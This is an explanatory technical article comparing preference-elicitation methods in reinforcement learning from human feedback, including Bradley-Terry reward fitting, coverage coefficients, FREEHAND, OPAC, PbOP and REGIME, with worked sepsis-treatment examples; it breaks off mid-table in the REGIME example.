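# Preference-elicitation methods for learning from human feedback: how they differ in data needs, robustness and guarantees

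## What the methods do and how they are compared

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to behave in ways that increase a numerical reward. For many tasks, nobody knows how to specify that reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that helps people around the house. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the objective from people. In its most common form, a person compares two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, a program fits a reward function to many such choices, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the system on that function. Two groups independently proposed the idea in 2011, calling it preference-based reinforcement learning, and it has since become a standard stage in training large language models.

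Preference elicitation is the part of this process that chooses which pairs people are asked to compare. Some pairs yield far more information than others, so this choice largely determines how many human answers the system needs, and those answers are slow and expensive to collect. The methods differ first in where the pairs come from: a store of recorded behaviour, a simulator learned from such records, the live environment, or the model being trained.

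### Trajectories, policies and queries

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) uses the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, as one of its test problems. At each step, the patient is in some state (the clinical picture at that moment) and the doctor takes an action (a treatment). The patient's state then changes, partly by chance. A transition model assigns a probability to each possible next state, given the current state and action. A policy is the rule for choosing the action in each state. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions, from admission to the end of the episode, and its reward R is the sum of the rewards of its steps.

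A query puts two such trajectories in front of a clinician and asks which one went better. Doctors can often answer that even if they could not assign a number to every combination of blood pressure and drug dose. The hospital also has a second difficulty, which is that it cannot try out treatments to see what happens. It has records and it has experts, and the learning has to make do with both. This is the offline setting: no new interaction with the environment, though new human answers may still come in. (In the experiments of Pace and colleagues the patients are simulated, and the simulator's own reward function stands in for the clinician.)

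*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates the language-model case with an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and tells the user to check a current source. The user prefers the second answer. The prompt is the state and the whole response is one action, so the trajectory contains a single decision. Statisticians call this simplification a contextual bandit.

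Some theoretical work instead treats every token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action, but treating the whole response as a single decision is simpler. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the dynamics of text are deterministic, so there is nothing to explore. The next state is the text so far plus the new token. A sepsis method, by contrast, has to learn how patients respond to drugs before it can predict what a new policy would do. The drawback of the single-decision view is a coarser signal, because one reward covers the whole response and does not show which sentences were responsible for it.

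### From answers to a reward model

Nearly all the methods connect rewards to answers through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If trajectories A and B have true rewards R(A) and R(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If two items have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning. A difference of 1 gives the better item a 73% chance, and a difference of 5 gives it 99.3%. Only the difference enters the formula, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the reward. Adding 100 to every score, for example, leaves the predicted answers unchanged. For a language model, annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so even adding a different constant for each prompt would not change the predictions.

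Maximum likelihood fits the reward model. For every candidate reward function one computes the probability that it gives to the answers people actually gave, and keeps the function for which this is highest. In logarithms, the fit maximises the sum, over all answers, of

log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)).

Liu and colleagues note that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, fitting it to comparisons is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the preferred response's features and the rejected one's. A response's features can be the internal representation that a language model computes for it, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B. In practice, developers usually replace the model's output layer with one that produces a single score, then train the whole network on the comparisons.

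If one item wins every comparison it enters, the likelihood keeps rising as that item's reward rises, so the data alone don't determine a finite reward for it. Theorists avoid this by assuming that rewards lie in a bounded range.

A best fit also gives no indication of how far to trust it, and for this the theory uses a confidence set. Take the best-fitting reward function and keep every other function that explains the answers nearly as well. Pace and colleagues define "nearly" through the average log-likelihood ratio: a candidate stays in the set if

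average of log( P_best(answer) / P_candidate(answer) ) ≤ β, with β = (c/N) · log(𝒩/δ).

N is the number of answers, 𝒩 measures how rich the class of candidate functions is, δ is the allowed failure probability, and c is a constant. With β of this size, the set contains the true reward function with probability at least 1 − δ/2, provided the class contains it. Every function in the set then predicts preferences close to the true ones on average over pairs like those people have compared, with a typical error that shrinks like 1/√N. On other kinds of pairs, functions in the set may still disagree widely, and much of the difference between elicitation methods is in how they handle those pairs.

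The same construction gives confidence sets for transition models, with recorded state changes in place of answers. A cautious method uses a confidence set to choose the policy with the best worst-case result across the models in the set (pessimism). A method that is still gathering information instead tries behaviour that would be best under some model in the set (optimism).

### Why lopsided comparisons carry little information

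An answer reveals something about a probability, while the policy needs rewards, and the exchange rate between the two can be terrible. It depends on the slope of σ. Where the curve is steep, a small error in the estimated probability means a small error in the estimated reward difference. Where it is flat, the same small error in probability is compatible with a huge error in reward. The slope is

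σ'(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) = e⁻ˣ / (1 + e⁻ˣ)²,

and its reciprocal is

1/σ'(x) = eˣ(1 + e⁻ˣ)² = 2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ.

The reciprocal of the logistic function's slope is smallest, at 4, when the two items are equally good, and grows as the reward difference moves away from zero. The factor κ (kappa) in the published bounds is the largest value of this reciprocal over all possible reward differences, which occurs at the largest difference. By the mean value theorem, the error in a reward difference is at most κ times the error in the corresponding preference probability. Since the error in probability shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of answers, estimating a reward difference to within ε takes a number of answers proportional to κ²/ε².

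| Largest reward difference | Chance that the better item wins | κ | κ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | about 5 | about 26 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 150 | about 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 22,000 | about 485 million |

Two reward models might disagree about whether the difference in reward between two responses is 5 or 6. If it is 5, the worse response wins about once in 149 comparisons. If it is 6, it wins about once in 404. An annotator could choose the same response a hundred times without showing which model is right. If the models instead put the difference at 0 and 1, they would predict win rates of 50% and 73%, and a few dozen answers would usually be enough to tell which is right.

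This case is common, because many prompts have one right answer, and it nearly always beats a wrong one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that if the current model's responses are only compared with those of a much weaker model, they always win, even when they are mediocre, and the comparisons give almost no information about how to improve. In control problems, long trajectories cause the same difficulty. If each step can earn up to one point, the best and worst ten-step treatments can differ by 10, which already puts κ at 22,000. Comparing single actions instead of whole trajectories can shrink this difference, which is why Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) analyse that variant in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

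Since κ grows exponentially with the reward range, so do the bounds that contain it. Chen and colleagues prove that online learning can avoid this exponential growth, which researchers had suspected might be unavoidable. Their algorithm replaces the opponent in stages with a better one, so that the comparisons never stay lopsided for long, and its bound grows with the seventh power of the range. This is a real improvement for strongly lopsided problems but not for moderate ones, because the seventh power is larger than κ² for ranges between about 2 and 6, leaving aside constants and the other factors.

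Published expressions for κ differ. Zhan and colleagues define it as above and give its value as 2 + exp(2r_max) + exp(−2r_max), where r_max is the largest reward difference. The derivation gives r_max instead of 2r_max in the exponents, and they use the smaller exponent later in the same paper. Kaufmann and colleagues list κ in their tables as the smallest slope of σ, but they evidently mean the reciprocal.

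### Two budgets under one name

"Sample complexity" means the number of samples a method needs to reach a given quality. In this field, the samples can be either data about the environment or answers from people. A hospital may have a million recorded state changes but be able to afford only three hundred answers from specialists.

The two budgets buy different things. In the bounds of Pace and colleagues the suboptimality gap, meaning the difference in true expected reward between the best policy and the learned one, splits into two terms. One comes from errors in the transition model and shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded transitions. The other comes from errors in the reward model, carries the factor κ, and shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. More answers do nothing for the transition term. If the records alone leave a gap of ε_T, and the target is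 a total gap of ε, the number of answers needed grows like 1/(ε − ε_T)². When ε_T takes up half of the target, the method needs four times as many answers as it would with a perfect transition model; at nine tenths, a hundred times as many. (The errors can also cancel by luck, and Pace and colleagues construct a small example in which they do, but nobody can plan on it.)

Zhan and colleagues count trajectory pairs and human answers separately, and their comparison with an earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) shows why this matters. With S states, A actions and d reward features, the earlier algorithm needs (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε² trajectory pairs, up to constants and logarithms, and a human answer for each. Zhan and colleagues' algorithm needs as many pairs but only κ²d²/ε² answers, because it learns the transitions without human help. For a problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions,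 10 features and a reward range of 1, this reduces the number of answers from about 100 million to about 2,600, both still to be divided by ε². With a reward range of 10 the saving almost disappears, because κ grows with the range and κ²d² alone is then near 50 billion. These figures are useful for comparing how methods scale, but not for forecasting how much labelling a real project will need.

Experiments can mislead in the same way if the reader looks at only one count, such as the number of answers. In the sepsis simulation of Pace and colleagues, a method with access to the live environment came within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale of 100, after about 75 answers, while their own offline method needed about 225. But the first method also kept collecting new trajectories to improve its transition model, which is not possible with real patients.

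The environment budget is barely a constraint for language models, because producing another response takes only computing time. Human answers are still scarce, and prompts that resemble those of real users are to some extent scarce too.

### Regret and the quality of the final policy

Guarantees also differ in what they count as a loss. Regret is the sum of the suboptimality gaps of all the policies the system used while learning. A final-policy guarantee covers only the policy produced at the end, which is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. If the system learns on actual patients, regret is the right measure, because every poor policy used along the way would harm somebody. If it learns in a simulator or from old records, only the final policy affects anyone, so a final-policy guarantee is enough.

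A regret bound gives a final-policy bound through online-to-batch conversion. If total regret after T rounds is at most C√T, the average gap per round is at most C/√T. A policy drawn at random from the T policies has an expected gap equal to that average, so C²/ε² rounds are enough to bring it down to ε. A final-policy bound does not imply a regret bound, because an algorithm may spend a long exploration phase on very bad but informative policies and still return an excellent one.

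Zhan and colleagues also object to the regret-minimising work on practical grounds. Its algorithms alternate between collecting trajectories, asking people for feedback and updating the models, so they need a person in every round, whereas developers in practice gather most of their labels in bulk. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues lists the two types of guarantee in the same column for online methods, so numbers from different rows are often not comparable. Offline methods have a separate table with bounds on the final performance gap.

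### The published comparison

Pace and colleagues compare six methods, including their own, Sim-OPRL, on four properties. PbOP and REGIME (the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues) collect trajectories in a live environment. FREEHAND learns from comparisons that are already labelled, while OPRL picks pairs from stored trajectories. MoP-RL and Sim-OPRL use a learned model of the environment.

| Method | Offline | Policy-based sampling | Robustness guarantees | Practical implementation |
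|---|---|---|---|---|
| PbOP | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| MoP-RL | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| REGIME | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| FREEHAND | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| OPRL | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Sim-OPRL | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The table comes without definitions of its columns, so their meaning has to come from the way Pace and colleagues use the terms elsewhere.

A tick under "offline" means that the method collects no new data from the real environment. It may still ask people for new labels, as OPRL and Sim-OPRL do, whereas FREEHAND uses only the labels it is given.

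"Policy-based sampling" means that the method picks particular policies and runs them to produce the pair for comparison. Running them in a learned model counts, as the Sim-OPRL row shows. PbOP and Sim-OPRL pick policies that could still be the best, while REGIME picks policies whose trajectories cover the space of reward features. The alternative is to take pairs from a dataset, either at random or because the current reward models make different predictions about them.

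Pace and colleagues use "robustness" to mean worst-case performance over the models that fit the data, not tolerance of annotators who answer wrongly. The learned policy should do well even if the true reward function and transition model are the least favourable ones in the confidence sets. FREEHAND and Sim-OPRL fit this definition because they optimise for the worst case directly. PbOP, which is optimistic, and REGIME, which takes the best policy under its fitted model, fit it less well. Their ticks make sense only in a looser reading, that somebody has proved a performance bound that holds whichever model in the assumed class is the true one. OPRL's cross seems to reflect the original 2022 work, because Pace and colleagues prove a bound for OPRL's way of choosing pairs in their own paper.

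The last column shows whether the method's inventors supplied a version that runs. PbOP has a cross, but Pace and colleagues built a modified version for their experiments (the live-environment method in the sepsis comparison above) and warn that its guarantees may not hold after the changes. Sim-OPRL's four ticks also call for caution, because the robustness tick applies to an idealised algorithm with exact confidence sets, while the tick for practical implementation applies to a program that approximates those sets with a few neural networks.

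## Learning from comparisons that are already labelled

Sometimes no more comparisons can be collected. If the clinicians who compared the sepsis records are no longer available, for example, we have only a fixed set of trajectories and answers, and we must decide how far to trust those answers. This matters a great deal because the treatment with the highest fitted reward is often one that people have rarely compared with others.

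### Why the highest fitted reward misleads

Suppose the dataset covers three treatments, A, B and C. A beat B in 60 of 100 comparisons, C beat B in 2 of 3, and nobody compared A with C. In the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted advantage of A or C over B is the logarithm of its ratio of wins to losses against B. The standard error of that estimate, the usual measure of sampling noise, is about 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)) for n comparisons and a win rate of p.

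| Treatment | Record against B | Fitted advantage over B | Standard error | One standard error below (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 100 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 2 of 3 | 0.69 | 1.22 | −0.53 |

A system that simply maximises the fitted reward prescribes C, based on only three comparisons. If C were only as good as B, it would still win at least two of the three half of the time. The risk of choosing a treatment that won by chance grows with the number of options. If we added twenty treatments, each with a true chance of only 25% of beating B, and compared each with B three times, any one of them would have a 16% chance of winning at least twice. The chance that at least one of the twenty would do so is 97%, and that treatment would then have a higher fitted reward than A.

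Pessimism instead ranks the treatments by a cautious estimate. At one standard error below the fitted value, A is still 0.20 better than B while C is 0.53 worse, so the system prescribes A. The degree of caution matters, since at two standard errors A's lead over B also disappears. If the fitted values for A and C are exactly right, prescribing A loses 0.29 of reward per patient relative to C, and nobody can discover this loss without new comparisons.

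### What Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turn this intuition into theorems. They start with the single-decision setting and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. They restate an earlier result that the fitted weights θ̂ approach the true weights θ* as the number n of comparisons grows. With probability at least 1 − δ,

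‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/n).

This is good news for the plain estimate only on average, because the left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in the reward differences of the recorded pairs, which weights each treatment by how often it appears. In the example, the expected squared error is 0.04 for A and 1.5 for C. Although C's error is 36 times as large, A and C each contribute about 0.04 to the average once weighted by their shares of the 103 comparisons. A policy that always prescribes C depends on C's error alone.

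Zhu and colleagues show that on some problems, the policy with the highest fitted reward has an expected gap of at least 0.1 at every sample size above one. More data can fail to help because, for example, another 10,000 comparisons of A with B would leave C's record at 2 of 3. Under the same coverage condition, a pessimistic version of this policy has a gap that shrinks like √((d + log(1/δ))/n).

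Many projects ask annotators to rank K responses instead of comparing two. For this case the paper uses the Plackett-Luce model, in which a person picks the best of the K responses with probability proportional to exp(reward), then the best of those that remain, and so on down the list. OpenAI took a simpler approach with InstructGPT, the model it trained in 2022 to follow instructions. It split every ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so that a ranking of four responses became six pairs, and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to those. Such pairs are not independent, because a ranking that puts x above y and y above z also puts x above z.

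Zhu and colleagues prove that the shortcut converges and that, combined with pessimism, it gives a near-optimal policy. But fitting the likelihood of the whole ranking gives estimates with lower variance in large samples, so developers who already have rankings can learn more from them that way. Zhu and colleagues also point out that developers can implement pessimism by regularising policy training, as InstructGPT did by keeping the trained model close to its starting point.

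### FREEHAND step by step

Zhu and colleagues' guarantees assume linear rewards and, for problems with several steps, known transitions. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the group behind REGIME, removes both restrictions. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, takes N labelled pairs of trajectories, with one trajectory in each pair drawn from a distribution μ₀ and the other from μ₁. The candidate reward functions can be neural networks, and the reward may depend on the whole trajectory instead of being a sum over its steps.

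If the transitions are known, FREEHAND works as follows.

1. Fit the reward function by maximum likelihood.
2. Build the confidence set around this fit.
3. Return the policy π with the highest value of

min over r in the confidence set of [ J(π; r) − average of r(τ) for τ drawn from μ_ref ],

where J(π; r) is the expected reward of π if r were the true reward function, and μ_ref is a fixed reference distribution of trajectories.

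The reference term is needed because comparisons show only differences in reward, so a worst case must be defined relative to something. The choice of reference can change which treatment is selected. In the three-treatment example, pessimism relative to B selects A. Relative to C, A scores −0.29 with a standard error of 1.24, B scores lower still, and C scores exactly 0 with no uncertainty, so pessimism selects C.

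Zhan and colleagues recommend using the recorded trajectories, either μ₀ or μ₁, as the reference. In the example, either choice leads back to A. The best worst-case score also cannot be below zero, because the recorded behaviour scores zero against itself under every reward function. If the true reward function is in the confidence set, the returned policy is therefore at least as good as the behaviour in the data.

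When the transitions are unknown, FREEHAND also uses the same trajectories to build a confidence set of transition models for each time step. It then plans against the worst combination of reward function and transition models. These one-step models are enough even when the reward depends on the whole trajectory, because together they determine how likely any trajectory is.

Planning against the worst model is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues sketch a workable relaxation that replaces the strict boundary of the confidence set with a penalty for fitting the answers badly. A program would then alternate between a gradient step that improves the policy and one that makes the reward function less favourable to it.

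With known transitions, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a target policy and the policy that FREEHAND returns is at most

√( c · C_r² · κ² · log(𝒩/δ) / N ).

The factor κ for lopsided comparisons and the richness 𝒩 of the reward class are as before, c is a constant, and C_r measures coverage. Unknown transitions add a term H · r_max · √( c · C_P² · log(H·𝒩_P/δ) / N ), where H is the number of steps, r_max is the largest possible reward of a trajectory, and C_P and 𝒩_P measure coverage and richness for the transition models. FREEHAND learns the transitions only from labelled trajectories, so both terms contain the same N, which does not count a hospital's million unlabelled records.

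### Covering one policy, and covering whole trajectories

The concentrability coefficient C_r compares the errors that matter with the errors that the data can detect. For a candidate reward function r and two trajectories, let

e(τ⁰, τ¹) = [r*(τ⁰) − r*(τ¹)] − [r(τ⁰) − r(τ¹)]

be the error that r makes in the reward difference, where r* is the true reward function. Then C_r is the largest value, over all r in the class, of

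(average of e when τ⁰ comes from the target policy and τ¹ from μ_ref) / √(average of e² over pairs like those recorded),

or zero if that value is negative. This is a single-policy coefficient, meaning that the data must cover the target policy but can miss every other policy entirely. In the three-treatment example, with B as the reference, C_r is about 1.01 for the policy that always prescribes A and 5.9 for the one that always prescribes C. The number of comparisons in the bound grows with C_r², so a guarantee of doing as well as C takes about 33 times as many.

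Long trajectories are much harder to cover. The trajectory-level coefficient C_tr is the largest ratio, over all trajectories, between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. If the reward class is rich enough, C_r can be as large as √C_tr. The per-step coefficient is the largest such ratio for a single state and action at one step. Suppose the target policy always gives drug 1, while the doctors in the records tossed a coin every day between drug 1 and drug 2. The per-step ratio is 2, but the trajectory-level ratio is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for a ten-day course and more than a million for a twenty-day course. In the worst case, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the trajectory-level ratio.

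Ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the records show the reward of every step, can work with per-step coverage. Zhan and colleagues prove that learning from preferences between trajectories cannot do so in general, and their proof can be restated for the hospital. Suppose the patient's state never changes and only the last two days affect the outcome. In every record, the doctors gave drug 1 on one of those days and drug 2 on the other. Either drug 1 earns one point a day and drug 2 earns nothing, or the reverse. The best course gives the better drug on both days and earns two points, but every recorded course earns exactly one point in both cases. All the answers are therefore coin tosses, and no number of them can show which drug is better. Whatever policy the system picks, its shortfalls in the two cases add up to two points, so it loses at least one point in one of them. Yet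 the per-step ratio is only 2 if half of the records have each order of the drugs. If the records had shown each day's reward, one patient's record would have been enough to identify the better drug.

A separate lower bound shows that the error can grow with C_tr whatever method is used. In its hard case, the reward depends on the complete course of treatment. A full course of drug 1 is either slightly better or slightly worse than every other course, and all the others are equally good. Each recorded course is a full course of drug 1 with probability 1/C and a full course of drug 2 otherwise. Only comparisons between the two are informative, and with C = 1,000 they make up about one comparison in 500. For large N, the error of any method is then at least of order √((C − 1)/N), which nearly matches FREEHAND's dependence on coverage and sample size.

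Asking about single actions avoids this problem. In another version of FREEHAND, annotators compare two actions in the same state, judging each by the total reward it would lead to if all later decisions were optimal. The algorithm fits these judgements and takes the action with the highest fitted value. It doesn't need pessimism because its coverage condition requires comparisons that include every action in the states the best policy visits. If the best action also leads the others by a fixed margin, the number of comparisons needed for a target gap of ε grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². But the question is harder to answer, since the clinician has to imagine ideal care for the rest of the stay instead of saying which of two patients did better.

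### When per-step coverage is enough

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (June 2026), Ren and Xie prove a bound for trajectory preferences that depends on per-step coverage, measured by the state-action concentrability coefficient C_sa. Their algorithm, OPAC, maintains a policy and a value function, which estimates the future reward of taking an action in a state.

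OPAC starts with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. In each round it finds step rewards and a value function that make the current policy look as bad as possible relative to the recorded actions. It penalises step rewards that fit the human answers poorly and value functions that are inconsistent with those rewards and the recorded transitions. The policy then shifts probability towards actions with higher values. After K rounds OPAC picks one of the K policies at random and uses it for the whole episode. With enough rounds and no approximation error, the leading term of the gap is of order H²·√(C_sa/n) for n labelled pairs, multiplied by constants that depend on the preference model.

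The saving comes from an inequality that Ren and Xie take from recent work by Yuan and colleagues. For any function g of state and action,

(average of Σg under the target policy)² ≤ H · C_sa · (average of (Σg)² in the data),

where Σg adds up g over the steps of a trajectory. Let g be the error in the step rewards. With ten steps and a per-step ratio of 2, the factor on the right is 20, where the trajectory-level coefficient was 1,024.

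The two-drug records violate this inequality. If g is +1 for drug 1 and −1 for drug 2 on the last two days, its sum is zero in every record but 2 for a policy that gives drug 1 twice. Ren and Xie rule such records out by assuming that the data came from a Markov policy, which chooses each action based only on the current state. If the state never changes, a Markov policy must choose the two days' drugs independently. With even odds, a quarter of the patients would receive drug 1 twice and another quarter drug 2 twice, and comparisons between those patients would show which drug is better.

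| | FREEHAND | OPAC with preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Any function of the whole trajectory | A sum of step rewards |
| Recorded behaviour | Any distribution of trajectories | One Markov policy |
| What the candidate classes must contain | The true reward function and, if unknown, the true transitions | The true step rewards, and value functions that stay in the class after a one-step update |
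| Coverage factor in the gap | C_r, at worst √C_tr | √C_sa |

The two results do not conflict, because the two-drug case needs records that no Markov policy could produce, and the case with the complete course needs a reward that is not a sum over steps. Ren and Xie show how much the form of the reward matters, using a task that succeeds only if every step succeeds, with a numerical outcome label on each trajectory. Any offline method may then need twice as many trajectories for each additional step, even when C_sa is at most 2. For twenty steps, their bound implies that more than 260,000 trajectories are needed to bring the expected gap below 1/8.

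The Markov assumption is the most worrying one in a hospital, because doctors remember what they tried yesterday and switch drugs if it did not work. An analyst could restore the assumption by adding the treatment history to the state, but this would reduce coverage. In the two-drug records, no patient who received drug 1 on the first day received it again on the second, so C_sa becomes infinite once the state includes the previous drug. The better bound more plausibly applies to a robot whose logged controller acted only on the recorded state.

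The constants in OPAC's preference bound may also be large, because Ren and Xie treat the preference model as fixed. Total reward can range up to H, and κ, the corresponding factor in FREEHAND's bound, grows exponentially with that range. Their matching lower bound covers only numerical labels, for which a method needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, compared with a known lower bound of H³/ε² when every step's reward is visible.

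### Restricting the reward model to what the data covers

Nobody can compute C_r from a dataset, because its definition contains the true reward function. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise this as a practical objection to all these coefficients in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and work with the parameters of the reward model instead. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied lopsided comparisons.) For each recorded pair, they take the gradient of the predicted reward difference with respect to the parameters. They then average the outer products of these gradients to get a matrix. Its smallest eigenvalue, α, measures how well the data determines the least certain direction in parameter space.

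If α is positive, the parameter error shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. For nonlinear reward models, the proof also requires a large enough sample and a tight enough limit on the size of the parameters. The earlier nonlinear bound of Zhu and colleagues includes a remainder that does not vanish as the data grows. A second version of the new bound replaces the unknown true parameters with the learned ones, so developers can calculate it. Chen and colleagues use these results to design an offline algorithm that restricts the parameters to the region that the dataset effectively covers. FREEHAND instead keeps poorly determined reward functions as candidates and chooses a policy that is robust to them.

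Requiring α to be positive is a much stronger condition than covering one good policy, because the data must contain information about every direction in parameter space. Each comparison contributes a single direction, so there must be at least as many comparisons as parameters. That is feasible for an output layer with 4,096 weights, but meeting the condition for all the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model would take at least seven billion comparisons.

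## Asking for preferences during or after exploration of a live environment

In the three-treatment example, nobody compared A with C, so a method restricted to the recorded answers must either accept A or take a risk on C. A system that can still act in the environment can instead run both treatments and ask an annotator which patient did better. It then has to decide which policies are worth running.

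### PbOP: running the policies that could still be best

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, propose Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP) for this setting. (This group is separate from the two Chen groups of 2025.) PbOP runs for K rounds of five steps each, with one question per round.

1. Fit a preference function to the past answers by least squares. This function gives the probability that any trajectory beats any other.
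2. Fit a transition model to the recorded state changes, also by least squares.
3. Build a confidence set around each fit. The uncertainty about a pair of trajectories is the largest disagreement between any two preference functions in the set. The uncertainty about transitions adds up over the steps of a trajectory.
4. Keep every policy that could still win at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. These policies form the candidate policy set.
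5. Take the two candidates whose trajectories have the greatest total uncertainty on average. Run each of them once in the live environment and ask an annotator which trajectory is better.

As a formula, a policy π stays in the candidate set if, for every rival π₀,

average of [ P̂(τ beats τ₀) + b(τ, τ₀) + c(τ) + c(τ₀) ] ≥ 1/2.

Here π produces τ and π₀ produces τ₀ in the fitted transition model, P̂ is the fitted preference probability, b is the uncertainty about the preference, and c is the uncertainty about the transitions.

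In the three-treatment example there are no transitions to learn. Suppose the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and we allow an uncertainty of one standard error. The fitted chance that B beats A is 40%, and the upper end of the range is 45%, so PbOP drops B. The fitted chance that C beats A is 57%, with a range from 28% to 82%, so PbOP keeps both A and C and compares them next. It makes no more comparisons with B, although the comparison of C with B is almost as uncertain.

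To train the transition model in step 2, PbOP takes each state and action it has visited and finds the scoring of next states on which the plausible transition models disagree most. It then fits the model to predict the average of that score. Ordinary methods of this kind fit the model to predict the value of the next state, but PbOP has no reward from which to compute a value.

These rules limit regret because the uncertainty bounds how much worse a candidate can be than the best policy. A round can therefore have high regret only if uncertainty is high, and its results then reduce that uncertainty.

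### What PbOP guarantees

PbOP's regret counts lost comparisons. The shortfall of a policy is the probability that the best policy beats it, minus 1/2, and regret adds up the shortfalls of both policies over all K rounds. With high probability it is at most of order

√(d_P · H · K · log 𝒩_P) + √(d_T · K · log 𝒩_T),

leaving out logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps, 𝒩_P and 𝒩_T measure the richness of the classes of transition models and preference functions, and d_P and d_T are their Eluder dimensions. In short, the bound is a polynomial in the dimensions and H, multiplied by √K. The number of states does not appear in it directly.

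The Eluder dimension of a class of functions is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each value is hard to predict from the earlier ones. A value is hard to predict if some pair of functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but differ clearly on the new one. For a table of n unrelated values the dimension is n, because no entry can be inferred from the others. For weighted sums of d known features it is about d, up to a logarithmic factor, because the values at d inputs with linearly independent features determine the rest.

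The bound avoids the factor κ for lopsided comparisons only if the preference probability itself is a weighted sum of features. If the probability is a logistic function of such a sum, the bound on the Eluder dimension grows by a factor of (κ/4)², the square of the ratio between the function's steepest and flattest slopes. For a reward range of 5, this factor is about 1,400, and the preference term of the regret bound becomes about 38 times as large.

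For the linear case, Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the transition model has d₁ features and the preference function d₂, PbOP's regret is at most of order d₁√(HK) + d₂√K, and on some problems every algorithm has a regret of at least order d₁√K + d₂√K. The bounds match except for a factor of √H in the first term and logarithmic factors. The proof starts from a problem in which the system learns only whether each episode succeeded. Such outcomes can be turned into preferences by running two episodes, preferring the successful one, and tossing a coin if both succeed or both fail. An algorithm that learned quickly from preferences would therefore also learn quickly from outcomes, and the proof shows that no algorithm can learn from outcomes faster than the stated rate.

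PbOP needs only a policy that beats or ties every other policy, not a Bradley-Terry reward. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) points out that this assumption always holds, because a randomised policy that meets it always exists. For example, suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. No reward function can produce this cycle, and none of the three beats or ties both others. But a policy that picks one of the three at random wins exactly half of its comparisons against each of them.

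Counting lost comparisons barely distinguishes a policy that nearly always loses by a little from one that always loses by a lot. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, measure regret in reward instead. They prove that the two measures agree within constant factors if the trajectory features and the reward weights both have length at most 1, which keeps reward differences small. Their algorithm predates PbOP and handles only finitely many states and actions, with a Bradley-Terry reward that may depend on the whole trajectory. For S states, d features and known transitions, the stated regret after T rounds is of order S·H·d·√T. This rate omits κ, although the radius of the confidence set is proportional to it.

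Chen and colleagues extend PbOP to rounds with n policies, in which annotators compare every pair of the resulting trajectories. For the same number of trajectories, this divides the preference term of the bound by √n. The extension saves trials in the environment rather than comparisons, since ten trajectories already require 45 comparisons. It therefore suits robots when trials are slow and annotators are inexpensive.

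### REGIME: exploring first and asking afterwards

PbOP needs an annotator in every round. REGIME, the algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, leaves all the questions until the exploration is over.

1. Explore the environment without any reward and learn a transition model.
2. In that model, choose N pairs of policies whose trajectories will together reveal as much as possible about the reward.
3. Run each pair once in the live environment.
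4. Send all N pairs of trajectories to annotators in one batch.
5. Fit the reward function by maximum likelihood, and return the policy that it scores highest in the learned model.

REGIME can choose the pairs before it has any answers because it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Comparing two trajectories then gives information about the weights only along the difference between the trajectories' features. Let x be the difference between the average features of two policies. REGIME keeps an information matrix Σ, which starts as a multiple of the identity matrix, and adds xxᵀ for each pair of policies it chooses. The next pair is the one with the largest xᵀΣ⁻¹x. In ordinary linear regression, this quantity is proportional to the variance of the predicted difference in reward, so a large value means that the earlier comparisons leave that difference uncertain.

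Suppose three pairs of policies are available, with feature differences (1, 0), (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.8), and Σ starts as the identity matrix.

| Choice | Squared norm of (1, 0) | Squared norm of (0.9, 0) | Squared norm of (0, 0.8) | Chosen pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.64 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.64 | (0, 0.8) |
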